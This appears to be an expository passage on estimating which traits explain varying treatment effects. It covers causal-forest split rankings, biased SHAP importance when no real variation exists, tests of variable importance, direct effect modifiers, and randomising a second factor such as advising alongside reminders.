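The scores can also mislead about which traits accompany a strong response. Athey and colleagues ranked traits by how often their causal forest split on them, giving more weight to early splits. Age, grades and course credits scored highest, but the researchers caution that this measure doesn't show the direction or size of a difference. It can also understate the importance of yes-or-no traits, because a tree may need to split on them only once. One such trait, whether a student was still enrolled when the reminders went out, separated strong from weak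 responders as well as the forest's own estimates did.

Some rankings reflect no real differences. *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) simulated a treatment that worked equally well for everyone and recorded which of 30 biological markers had the highest SHAP importance. Each marker should have come first about 3 per cent of the time, but the random forest was biased towards some markers, so those came first more often. Researchers should therefore test whether the effect varies before they rank the variables that might explain the variation. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) provides such tests for single variables, which can also help doctors decide whether a variable is worth measuring in future patients.

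*From Tokens to Policy* (2026) tries to get closer to causes by looking for direct effect modifiers, a set of traits such that, once they are known, no other earlier trait helps predict the effect. In the reminder example, interest is the direct modifier, and past likes would no longer help predict the effect once the platform recorded interest. If the platform doesn't record it, past likes remain the best available predictor, and nothing in the data shows that they are only a stand-in.

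A college could test whether staying enrolled makes reminders work better by randomising extra advising that keeps students enrolled, separately from the reminders. If reminders then raised filing more among students offered advising than among other students, the offer would have caused the difference, though perhaps not only by keeping them enrolled. Alsobay and colleagues varied both chat and punishment, so they can estimate how chat changes the effect of punishment.
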